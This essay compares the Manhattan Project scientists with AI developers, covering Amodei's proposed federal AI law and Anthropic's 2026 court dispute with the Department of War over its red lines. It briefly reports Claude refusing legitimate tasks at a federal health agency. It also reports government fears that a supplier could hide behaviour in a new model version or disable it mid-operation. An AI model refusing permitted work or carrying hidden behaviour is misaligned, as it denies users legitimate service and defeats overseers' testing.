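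The commission's majority cited defects of character, above all a lie, rather than Oppenheimer's views about the bomb. In 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, had told him of a way to pass information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, waited months to report it, and then told security officers an invented story. That was a serious fault in the head of a secret laboratory. But Groves had known about it since 1943, and the commission had reviewed Oppenheimer's file in 1947 and cleared him. It reopened the matter only after he had made powerful enemies over the hydrogen bomb.

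In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission used the law that scientists had fought for against Oppenheimer, the best-known among them. It revoked his security clearance under the "character, associations, and loyalty" test in the Atomic Energy Act. In December 2022, 55 years after his death, Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules, but she did not retry the case.

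### Experts or a mass movement?

The events of 1945 and 1946 support Hansen's case for the builders' expertise and duty, because senators needed someone to explain fission and hardly anyone outside the project could. The events of 1949 support it less, since the government had the experts' advice and rejected it.

The record also partly supports the complaint that builders press for laws only after they have built the technology. The campaigners got a domestic law within a year of Hiroshima, before any agency or industry had much to lose from it, but they were too late to stop a Soviet bomb. AI developers who ask for laws now are doing so after releasing their current models but before anyone has built superintelligence, so their timing is better than the complaint suggests. But unlike the campaigners, they face an industry that is already rich. By mid-2026 investors valued Anthropic alone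 at close to $1 trillion, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

On 16 July 2026, more than a dozen Nobel laureates signed a new manifesto, the Rome Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons. Diaz-Maurin (2026), in *AI for peace*, reports their warning that combining the two technologies is rapidly eroding human control over decisions about humanity's survival. They urged leaders to halt both arms races and asked the public to mobilise. Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Sign the Rome Declaration on AI & Nuclear Weapons* invites anyone to add their name and call for disarming nuclear systems that use AI. Like Russell's manifesto, the declaration relies on its signatories' fame, and they have no work to withhold.

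In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) looks to ordinary voters instead, taking the nuclear freeze movement as his model. The movement began in 1980 with a four-page proposal by Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student, for both the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Activists put the idea on the ballot in three districts of western Massachusetts, and 59 percent of voters approved it, although the same districts chose Ronald Reagan for president. Later ballot measures went before about a third of the American electorate, and nearly all of them passed. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York.

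Forsberg had predicted that a simple demand of both sides would attract people who were not drawn to technical campaigns against single weapons. Lovely, citing a history of the movement, says this opened up a debate long dominated by men with technical degrees. But Forsberg was herself an expert, and she turned expert knowledge into a question that anyone could vote on.

The freeze campaign had mixed results. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits it with stimulating a revolt in Congress, which in December 1982 held up money for the MX, a new long-range missile. No modern president had lost such a vote before, but Congress later paid for 50 of the missiles. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, and Reagan won 49 states the next year. In 1987 he signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much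 of that was due to the protesters and how much to Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader.

In *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) thinks AI's opponents have picked a bad model, and quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". But the proposal was for a mutual and verifiable halt, as the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* stresses. Krauthammer's criticism would be fairer against a freeze by one side. An AI freeze that bound only American companies would not be mutual, and so would lack the feature Forsberg thought most important.

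According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, people worried about AI have mostly worked behind the scenes, and they disagree about whether to seek broad public appeal. Others have begun organizing the public without waiting for them. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called on people to walk out on 20 October 2026, with partners that included a nurses' union, climate groups and the Women's March. This coalition resembles the one that backed the atomic scientists in 1946, when experts explained the issue to much larger groups that supplied the votes, and probably neither would have been enough alone.

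### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November 2026 Amodei outlined a federal law for the companies that build the most capable models. He still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", but would require the following:

- Companies assess the risks of each frontier model, including before they train it or use it internally.
- The government or licensed outsiders test models, and can block their release or further training.
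- Outside evaluators work inside each company with much the same access as its employees.
- A company waits before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the wait as 60 to 90 days.
- A company may not go past set levels of capability unless its safety and security have improved to match.

This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which earlier in the year called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of dangerous models. The embedded evaluators also address a problem identified in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that inspectors know less than the people they inspect. But they only reduce the problem, because the company still owns what they evaluate.

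David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry has gained control of its regulator. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, but the makers of small, specialised models can't. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, had already objected in September that the big companies don't need to capture rules they originated. From the left, Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulation.

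Sacks's point about small models mostly doesn't apply, because the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. Two other parts of the plan are also hard to explain as self-interest. Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). An industry writing rules to benefit itself would normally ask for the opposite of both. The charge of self-interest is stronger against the parts that Amodei leaves open, because whoever sets the capability levels could choose ones that Anthropic passes and a new competitor doesn't.

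Sacks has also said that making AI safe is up to its developers (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Together, his two positions leave only voluntary measures. Amodei replies that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". VandeHei and Allen counted eleven weeks between Amodei's first and second appeals, and no new laws passed in that time.

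### Can a company do the scientists' job?

The scientists of 1945 were partly self-interested. They wanted freedom to publish and government money for physics, and the Atomic Energy Commission became a generous patron. But none of them had a commercial stake in the bomb, whereas Anthropic sells the product it wants Congress to regulate. Scientific American noted that when Anthropic called for a pause earlier in 2026, it had filed to sell shares to the public only days before, and that sceptics saw such warnings as business strategy. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, adds that the shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei's November essay. One day's trading proves little about motive, but investors plainly did not expect the plan to ruin the company.

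A financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Bethe and the physicist Richard Garwin became models of the independent scientist through their article against missile defence. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) retells the historian Benjamin Wilson's discovery that both had contracts with weapons makers at the time, and that their first draft had supported the system. Other physicists could still check whether cheap decoys would fool an interceptor. Outsiders can't check most of what an AI company says about a model it hasn't released, so the company's interests matter more.

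A company can therefore do part of the scientists' job. It can explain the technology, publish evidence against its own products, and support rules that would cost it money. It can also follow those rules before they become law, as Anthropic has partly done by delaying its next model. It can't judge independently where the limits should be, and its employees can't easily do so either if they hold its shares.

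The scientists' campaign helped create the Atomic Energy Commission, but from 1954 the commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and critics came to think it neglected safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. An AI regulator would also be tempted to neglect safety if its staff came from AI companies and expected to return to them. Congress could reduce this temptation by barring people with shares in AI companies from setting the capability levels, and by having the embedded evaluators report to the regulator instead of to the company where they work.

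## What happened when an AI company refused its government?

Before Amodei asked Congress for limits on AI, Anthropic tried to set two of its own in its dealings with the US Department of War. The department rejected them, and in February 2026 the company refused the department's terms. The government then tried to shut Anthropic out of all federal and military business. One court has ruled that this was illegal, another has upheld part of it, and the dispute continues.

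### The contract and the red lines

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The fullest account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, who relied mostly on undisputed facts.

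The department got looser terms than ordinary customers. It could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. These two prohibitions were Anthropic's red lines. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and it couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do.

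At first the department did not treat the red lines as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two red lines. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering that every contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

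Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, exchanged drafts from December to March. Amodei gave a different reason for each red line. He thought that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, agencies can lawfully buy records of people's movements, and a model could combine millions of them into profiles of individuals.

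The first reason is about Anthropic's models, which it knows better than anyone. The second is a judgement about American law, on which an AI company has no special expertise. The first would stop applying if the models became reliable enough, and the second if Congress updated the law.

### The ultimatum

On 24 February Amodei met Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers, none of whom would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude, and threatened two consequences if it refused.

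One was a supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which lets the military exclude its products. The other was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government require companies to put defence orders first. Hegseth said he might use it to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Lin thought the threats contradicted each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is essential. They are somewhat less inconsistent than that, because a military that depends on a product has good reason to fear a supplier who might withhold it. But that fear hardly explains why the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new Mythos model in April, when the designation was in force or under appeal.

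Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the department and some others six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's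 computing power.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal finding on 3 March. Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The government's reasons

Commanders need to know that a system will work in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer under attack may not have time for that call. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in operational decisions, but having to make that call would be enough to worry a commander.

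Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports in the court record identify the operation as the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

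Claude had also refused some tasks from government users. The refusals described in Lin's order happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. These refusals are weak evidence that Claude Gov would fail in combat, but they show that restrictions in a model's training can interfere with legitimate work.

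The department denied wanting to do what the red lines prohibited. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, accepting the red lines would have restricted it little in practice. But people can disagree about what counts as mass surveillance, and a contractual ban would have let a company dispute a lawful order.

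Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it, but he objects when a supplier of critical AI "reserves control over lawful military uses" of its product.

These are good reasons to buy from somebody else, and nobody in the case disputes the department's right to do so. To keep Claude out of its contractors' work as well, the department needed to show that Anthropic was a danger. Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Anthropic answered with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the department and its cloud providers test each new version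 before using it.

The government offered no evidence against this. It now argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in the next version, and that testers could miss it because nobody fully understands how such a model works. That is a real problem, but the government conceded that it applies to every company's models. According to Lin, Anthropic differed only in that the department no longer trusted it, partly because of what Michael called its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

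The government could fairly reply that a supplier who openly objects to some lawful uses is more likely to train its next model to refuse them. But a supplier who had the same objections and kept quiet would have passed this test, even though that supplier would be more dangerous to rely on.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained. Anthropic therefore sued in both San Francisco and Washington on 9 March.

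| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 law on military technology | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
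| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside on 27 August | The court upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September |

Lin first stepped in on 26 March, with a preliminary injunction that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. It left the department free to stop buying from Anthropic in the ordinary way. In August she made a final ruling for the company on almost every claim:

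- The government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which violates the First Amendment's protection of speech.
- It gave Anthropic no notice and no chance to respond before acting, and showed no emergency that would excuse this.
- Congress wrote the 2010 law to stop covert sabotage, and Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms.
- Hegseth declared that no milder measure would do, but nothing in the record shows that anyone had considered one.
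- The department's own rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The appeals court was more willing to defer to the military from the start. On 8 April it declined to suspend the second designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the D.C. Circuit's final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049, Judge Gregory Katsas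 wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority started from the broader words of the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes what each new version of Claude will do, and might deny the department a function it needs. In the majority's view, that counts as manipulation even when the company means well, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's inability to reach a deployed model was not decisive, since the department will need new versions. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of restricted models shutting down and causing military operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the majority's view, the president and the Secretary of War must balance the competing risks, as quoted in Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon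 supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

Henderson interpreted the same definition more narrowly. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she took it to mean deliberate subversion and deception. She did not think Congress had meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Henderson's interpretation seems to fit a law about security threats better. Under the majority's interpretation, any supplier who builds a limit into a product and can change it later could count as a risk.

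A company could be a supply-chain risk under one law and not the other because the laws are worded differently. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. But the two courts also disagreed about free speech and fair procedure, which the difference in wording can't explain.

On speech, the majority found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this, since he offered to drop the threat if the company agreed. Lin pointed to his announcement, which attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and to the government's later statement that it would have worried about hidden changes whatever the contract said. If that is true, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk. The evidence suggests that Hegseth wanted both to make Anthropic accept the term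 and to punish it for arguing in public. Under the rule Lin applied, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without the wish to punish, and she found that it had not proved this.

The majority said that any failure to give notice did no harm, because the department disclosed its reasons on 19 March and rejected Anthropic's reply in June. That chance to reply was a weak safeguard, since Hegseth had already publicly called his decision final.

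On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and protects an American company less than alleged foreign terrorist groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expected the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the ban across the rest of the government and from Hegseth's boycott.

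### What the other companies agreed to

In February, Elon Musk's xAI accepted all lawful uses of its Grok models, including on classified systems. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post on 27 February. Sam Altman said the agreement respected much the same two principles as Anthropic's, but it allowed use for all lawful purposes. Its passages on surveillance and weapons mostly restated existing law and department policy, whereas Anthropic had wanted limits beyond the law.

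In a staff memo leaked to The Information, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". OpenAI said it would run its models in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve employees with security clearances. That would give OpenAI more technical power over a deployed model than Anthropic ever had. If the department's main fear had been a supplier interfering during an operation, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

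Altman soon admitted that he had rushed the announcement. In early March OpenAI added a clause under which the department would not intentionally use the company's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the spring Google made an agreement for classified work, although hundreds of its employees had asked Sundar Pichai to refuse.

Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had already signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses that Anthropic had refused. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the risks in public. OpenAI and Google employees also filed a brief in Washington in their personal capacities. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over the agreement.

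Their companies signed anyway, so these protests achieved less than the one at Google in 2018. Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI from the military either, which is consistent with the replaceability argument. But the refusal may have improved the terms. OpenAI added its clause on surveillance after Anthropic had made the subject a public issue, and might not have done so otherwise.

### Comparisons with the bomb

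Torenberg published his story about McBombalds, the company that owns the atomic bomb, at the height of the dispute. The court record doesn't support the part about a switch that disarms the bomb near cities, because Anthropic could neither switch off a deployed model nor tell when the department had crossed a red line. In a closer version, Oppenheimer would sell Truman a working bomb in return for a promise not to drop it on a city. Truman might still object to the promise, but he would not have to worry that the company could disarm the bomb in flight.

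Claude's training can make it refuse a task, which resembles a switch. But the department could test a new version for such refusals before using it, and reject that version. Torenberg's comparison is better on another point, because McBombalds keeps its own arsenal, just as Anthropic keeps its models and decides what to build next. This gives Anthropic power that no scientist had in 1945.

Ackerman's view of AI as a weapon of mass destruction would support taking over Anthropic, or at least compelling it under the Defense Production Act. The government instead stopped buying Claude and left Anthropic free to build more powerful models and sell them to the public. After the war, Congress did not leave atomic bombs in private hands. The government's actions make more sense as punishment of a difficult supplier than as control of a weapon of mass destruction.

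Amodei has said that he identifies with Leo Szilard, and his company faced a similar choice. Groves made Szilard choose between his patents and his place on the project, much as Hegseth made Anthropic choose between its red lines and its military business. Szilard gave up the patents, whereas Anthropic kept its red lines. But Szilard saw leaving as desertion, and the Army ran the only American project he could work on, while Anthropic could lose the department's business and still have most of its customers.

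The government's case also resembles the one against Oppenheimer in 1954, when officials used a past they had known about for years. The department likewise knew about Anthropic's red lines when it gave the company its clearance, and described them as a threat only after the argument became public. In both cases the official reason was a lack of trust. But Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, whereas the government never showed that Anthropic had deceived it. Hegseth accused the company of "duplicity", while Lin described its position as forthright. The government did have a more practical reason to act against Anthropic, because the company refused to supply a service on the terms the government wanted, while Oppenheimer had only given unwelcome advice.

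### What Anthropic could do that the scientists could not

| | The bomb's scientists, 1942–54 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Groves considered interning Szilard, and the Army drafted Lomanitz | Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences |
| Compulsion | Groves made Szilard give up his patents or leave | Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not |
| Speech | Secrecy rules, with prison as the penalty | Amodei published his refusal and gave interviews |
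| Evidence | Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see much of it | The government filed its whole record in public |
| Final decision | The commission that had charged Oppenheimer also judged him | Federal judges have ruled against the government in one case and for it in the other |
| Other work | Scientists who left had to give up work on the bomb | Anthropic kept its commercial customers |

Being able to sue mattered most, because Lin suspended the harshest measures less than four weeks after they began. Anthropic told her that if the measures took full effect, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers had already contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since. Lin gave this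 little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company all that time, so its growth doesn't show that the penalties were mild.

Free speech also helped Anthropic. Its public refusal brought support from retired military officers, 149 former judges and its competitors' employees. But the refusal also gave Hegseth something to punish, and the company's public statements became part of the case against it. Szilard could not publish his petition, so he never had the chance to seek public support at that risk.

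A smaller company would have had much less protection. A start-up that sold mainly to the military might have lost its customers and investors before any judge ruled. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

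## Who should set the limits on use?

The courts have been deciding what the US government may lawfully do to a supplier that refuses its terms. Whether a supplier should set terms at all is a moral question, and most answers to it refer to the Manhattan Project. Some people think elected governments should decide how to use what they buy. Others think builders remain responsible for the uses they can foresee, whatever a government decides. A middle view is that builders should inform and advise the government but never overrule it.

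### Truman's meeting with Oppenheimer

Supporters of elected control like to cite Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman in the Oval Office on 25 October 1945. Oppenheimer wanted international control of atomic energy. Truman asked him when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Oppenheimer said he did not know, and Truman answered, "Never." At some point Oppenheimer said that he had blood on his hands, or perhaps that the scientists did.

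Contingent Magazine's *Blood on Our Hands* (2023) compares the surviving accounts of Oppenheimer's meeting with Truman. In a memo of May 1946, Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry baby" scientist who had spent most of the meeting wringing his hands. That December, David Lilienthal wrote in his journal that Truman claimed to have told Oppenheimer "the blood was on my hands — to let me worry about that". In the most famous version, Truman also offers Oppenheimer a handkerchief to wipe his hands. That detail comes from much later books with uncertain sources, and it probably never happened.

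Torenberg begins his essay with the scene in the film *Oppenheimer* where Truman waves a handkerchief and says that people in Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Torenberg calls this some of the film's best-grounded dialogue. Oppenheimer's remark about blood on his hands and Truman's description of him as a "cry baby" are well documented, but the speech about Hiroshima is the film's elaboration of what Truman probably told a colleague months later. Truman takes a more serious position in Lilienthal's journal, where he offers to carry the responsibility himself, than in the film, where he belittles Oppenheimer's part.

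### The case for elected government

Truman's position, put as an argument, is this:

1. A government that uses force acts for all its citizens and puts all of them at risk.
2. In a democracy, people whom the citizens can remove should make such decisions.
3. Citizens can't vote out a scientist or the head of a company.
4. So builders should not decide how the government uses what they have built.

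The second premise has force only if elected leaders actually decide. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* describes how Stimson and Groves briefed Truman for 45 minutes at most. Groves recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained, "I don't like to read papers." Truman then mostly let existing plans go ahead, so he claimed a larger role in the decision than he had played. But weak control by elected leaders is a reason to strengthen that control, and it doesn't give Oppenheimer a better claim to decide in their place.

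Pete Hegseth made the same argument in terms of government purchasing. In February 2026, he told Amodei that when the government buys Boeing aircraft, Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses them (CBS News, *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*). Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, goes further. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) summarises his argument that even a term as uncontroversial as "you cannot target innocent civilians" requires somebody to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Luckey thinks those are questions of government policy, and that a supplier who gets a say in them has taken over part of the government's job.

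The aircraft comparison is convincing for individual missions. It fits Anthropic's two red lines less well, and for different reasons.

Aircraft makers set limits on speed and load because they know how much stress their aircraft can withstand. Amodei objects to autonomous weapons mainly on similar technical grounds, arguing that today's models are too unreliable to run them. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he accepts that such weapons may prove critical to national defence. An air force can still choose to exceed a maker's limits in an emergency, so his objection supports a strong warning more clearly than it supports a ban.

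An aircraft has a pilot who can refuse an illegal order. Salon (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that constitutional protections depend on there being "humans who would, we hope, disobey" such orders. A fully autonomous weapon replaces the pilot as well as the plane, so its developer has to ask whether the weapon itself would refuse to fire on a crowd, which Boeing has never had to ask about its aircraft.

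Hegseth's comparison is strongest for the ban on mass surveillance, which is more like telling the air force where it may fly. But a buyer can accept limits on use and still command its own forces. The United States, for example, sells weapons to other countries on the condition that they use them only for certain purposes, such as legitimate self-defence. Elected governments set those conditions, though, so the practice doesn't prove that a company may do the same.

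### What builders are responsible for

In his *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995), Rotblat agreed that governments had decided to bomb Japan and to build up huge arsenals. But he thought scientists on both sides had kept the arms race going. He quoted Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, who said it was "the man in the laboratory" who first proposed each new warhead, not the commander in the field. Rotblat's position can be set out like this:

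1. People share responsibility for a wrong if they knowingly help to bring it about and could have done otherwise.
2. Builders make the use possible, and they often foresee it earlier and more clearly than officials or voters.
3. An official's decision to use their work does not undo their contribution.
4. So builders should find out what others intend to do with their work, warn about it, and sometimes withhold it.

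Rotblat (2003) wrote in *Science and Human Values* that "knowledge brings responsibility." He thought a scientist who discovers a hidden and harmful application should tell the relevant authorities or, if need be, the public, and he wanted a law to protect those who do. At a meeting reported in Physics World's *Nobel Prize winner calls for ethics oath*, the mathematician Michael Atiyah similarly argued that scientists have a duty to inform others of the dangers in their work because they can interpret complex data that others can't. Special knowledge is a good reason to require builders to disclose dangers, but a much weaker reason to let them set the limits on use, because someone can understand a reactor well and still have poor judgement about war.

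Rotblat therefore needs his first premise, which is about complicity, meaning taking part in somebody else's wrong. Philosophers usually judge complicity by how much a person contributed, what they knew, and what alternatives they had. The young women who watched the dials at Oak Ridge each contributed very little and did not know what they were making. Even if the bombing of Hiroshima was wrong, they were hardly complicit in it. Oppenheimer bore far more responsibility, because he directed the laboratory, knew that the target would be a city, and put his name to the advice to use the bomb when he could have declined.

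Truman couldn't relieve Oppenheimer of responsibility by saying the blood was on his own hands, because accepting responsibility doesn't remove anyone else's. A getaway driver who knows about the robbery doesn't become innocent when the robber confesses to planning it. But a person can be complicit only in a wrong. If the bombing was justified, as Truman believed, Oppenheimer had helped to do something terrible but right. A builder who refuses on grounds of complicity therefore has to judge whether the use is wrong, and may judge badly.

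Applied to AI, the test puts most of a developer's responsibility before delivery. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its maker can foresee few in detail. Anthropic couldn't see what the Department of War asked Claude to do, but it knew from the negotiations that the department refused to rule out two uses in the contract. The department said it had no wish to do either, so Anthropic's complicity was possible but not certain.

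Role responsibility, a term from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, means the duties that come with a position. A ship's captain must look after the passengers, a president must decide about war, and a laboratory director must say honestly whether a weapon will work. This supports Truman, since Oppenheimer's post gave him no authority over targets. But a role doesn't cancel the duties everybody has, so a captain who knowingly carries slaves can't excuse himself by saying that the owner chose the cargo.

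### Advice without a veto

The biologist Lewis Wolpert argued in a 2002 reply to Rotblat that scientific knowledge is morally neutral and that ethical questions arise only when someone applies it to make a product. He thought experts should not make ethical decisions for the public, because they may not share its values. In his view, their special duty is to make their knowledge and its possible applications public, and elected representatives should then decide. He also asked whether anyone would have praised Western scientists for refusing to build the bomb if Germany had built one and won the war.

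Wolpert's claim that knowledge is neutral doesn't help an AI company much, because a model for sale is a product, and by his own account ethics begins with products. His doubt about experts applies fully to the company. Amodei's training gives him a good deal of knowledge about whether a model is reliable, but no special knowledge about how much privacy Americans should give up for security.

Wolpert cites Oppenheimer as an authority for leaving decisions to elected representatives. Oppenheimer sometimes said this, but his fullest statement from 1945, a speech to the Association of Los Alamos Scientists on 2 November, is more complicated. He gave it eight days after he met Truman and shortly after he resigned as director. The laboratory has published it as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023).

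Its best-known passage seems to support Wolpert. Oppenheimer told his colleagues that a scientist believes it is good to give "to mankind at large the greatest possible power to control the world", and to let mankind use that power according to its own values. He also told them to take the greatest care to be honest when giving advice, and to separate what they knew to be true from what they hoped was true. He warned that officials often phrase questions in ways that make it hard to answer without being misleading.

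But "mankind at large" is not the US government. Oppenheimer objected to the "insistent note of unilateral responsibility" in Truman's recent statements about the bomb, and pointed out that there were 140 million Americans in a world of two billion people. Earlier in the speech he had suggested terms for an agreement between nations:

- Everyone would treat it as an interim solution and reconsider it within a year or two.
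- A joint commission would develop peaceful atomic energy, with powers that heads of state could not review.
- Countries would have to exchange scientists and students.
- Nobody would make any bombs.

This goes well beyond technical information, because Oppenheimer was arguing in some detail against his own president's policy. He still claimed no veto, since governments would have to agree to everything he proposed. The speech therefore fits the view that builders owe advice, if advice includes opinions about what the government should do, but not the narrower view that they should only supply facts.

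Two other remarks in the speech are awkward for anyone who wants to follow Oppenheimer's example. He said he could not have talked this way while he was director, and that he still could not reveal what officials had told him in confidence. An adviser on the inside learns more but can say less. In June 1945, he and the rest of the Scientific Panel had also disclaimed any special competence in politics. He also said the scientists had built the bomb because it was "an organic necessity", and that "if you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing". That would mean they had no choice and so no complicity, but Rotblat, also a scientist, had stopped in December 1944.

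Oppenheimer doesn't seem to have been satisfied by the excuse. In a later article quoted by Time, he wrote that a "troubled sense of responsibility" was nowhere more acute than among those who had worked on atomic weapons.

### Is refusal undemocratic?

Wiblin accepts part of Luckey's complaint. A government may reasonably prefer suppliers who attach no conditions, and may end its contract with one who does. But he thinks Luckey uses "democracy" to mean two different things. In his view, democracy requires elected leaders to make decisions about national security, but it doesn't require private people to supply their labour and products for any purpose, on whatever terms the government sets, "on pain of destruction".

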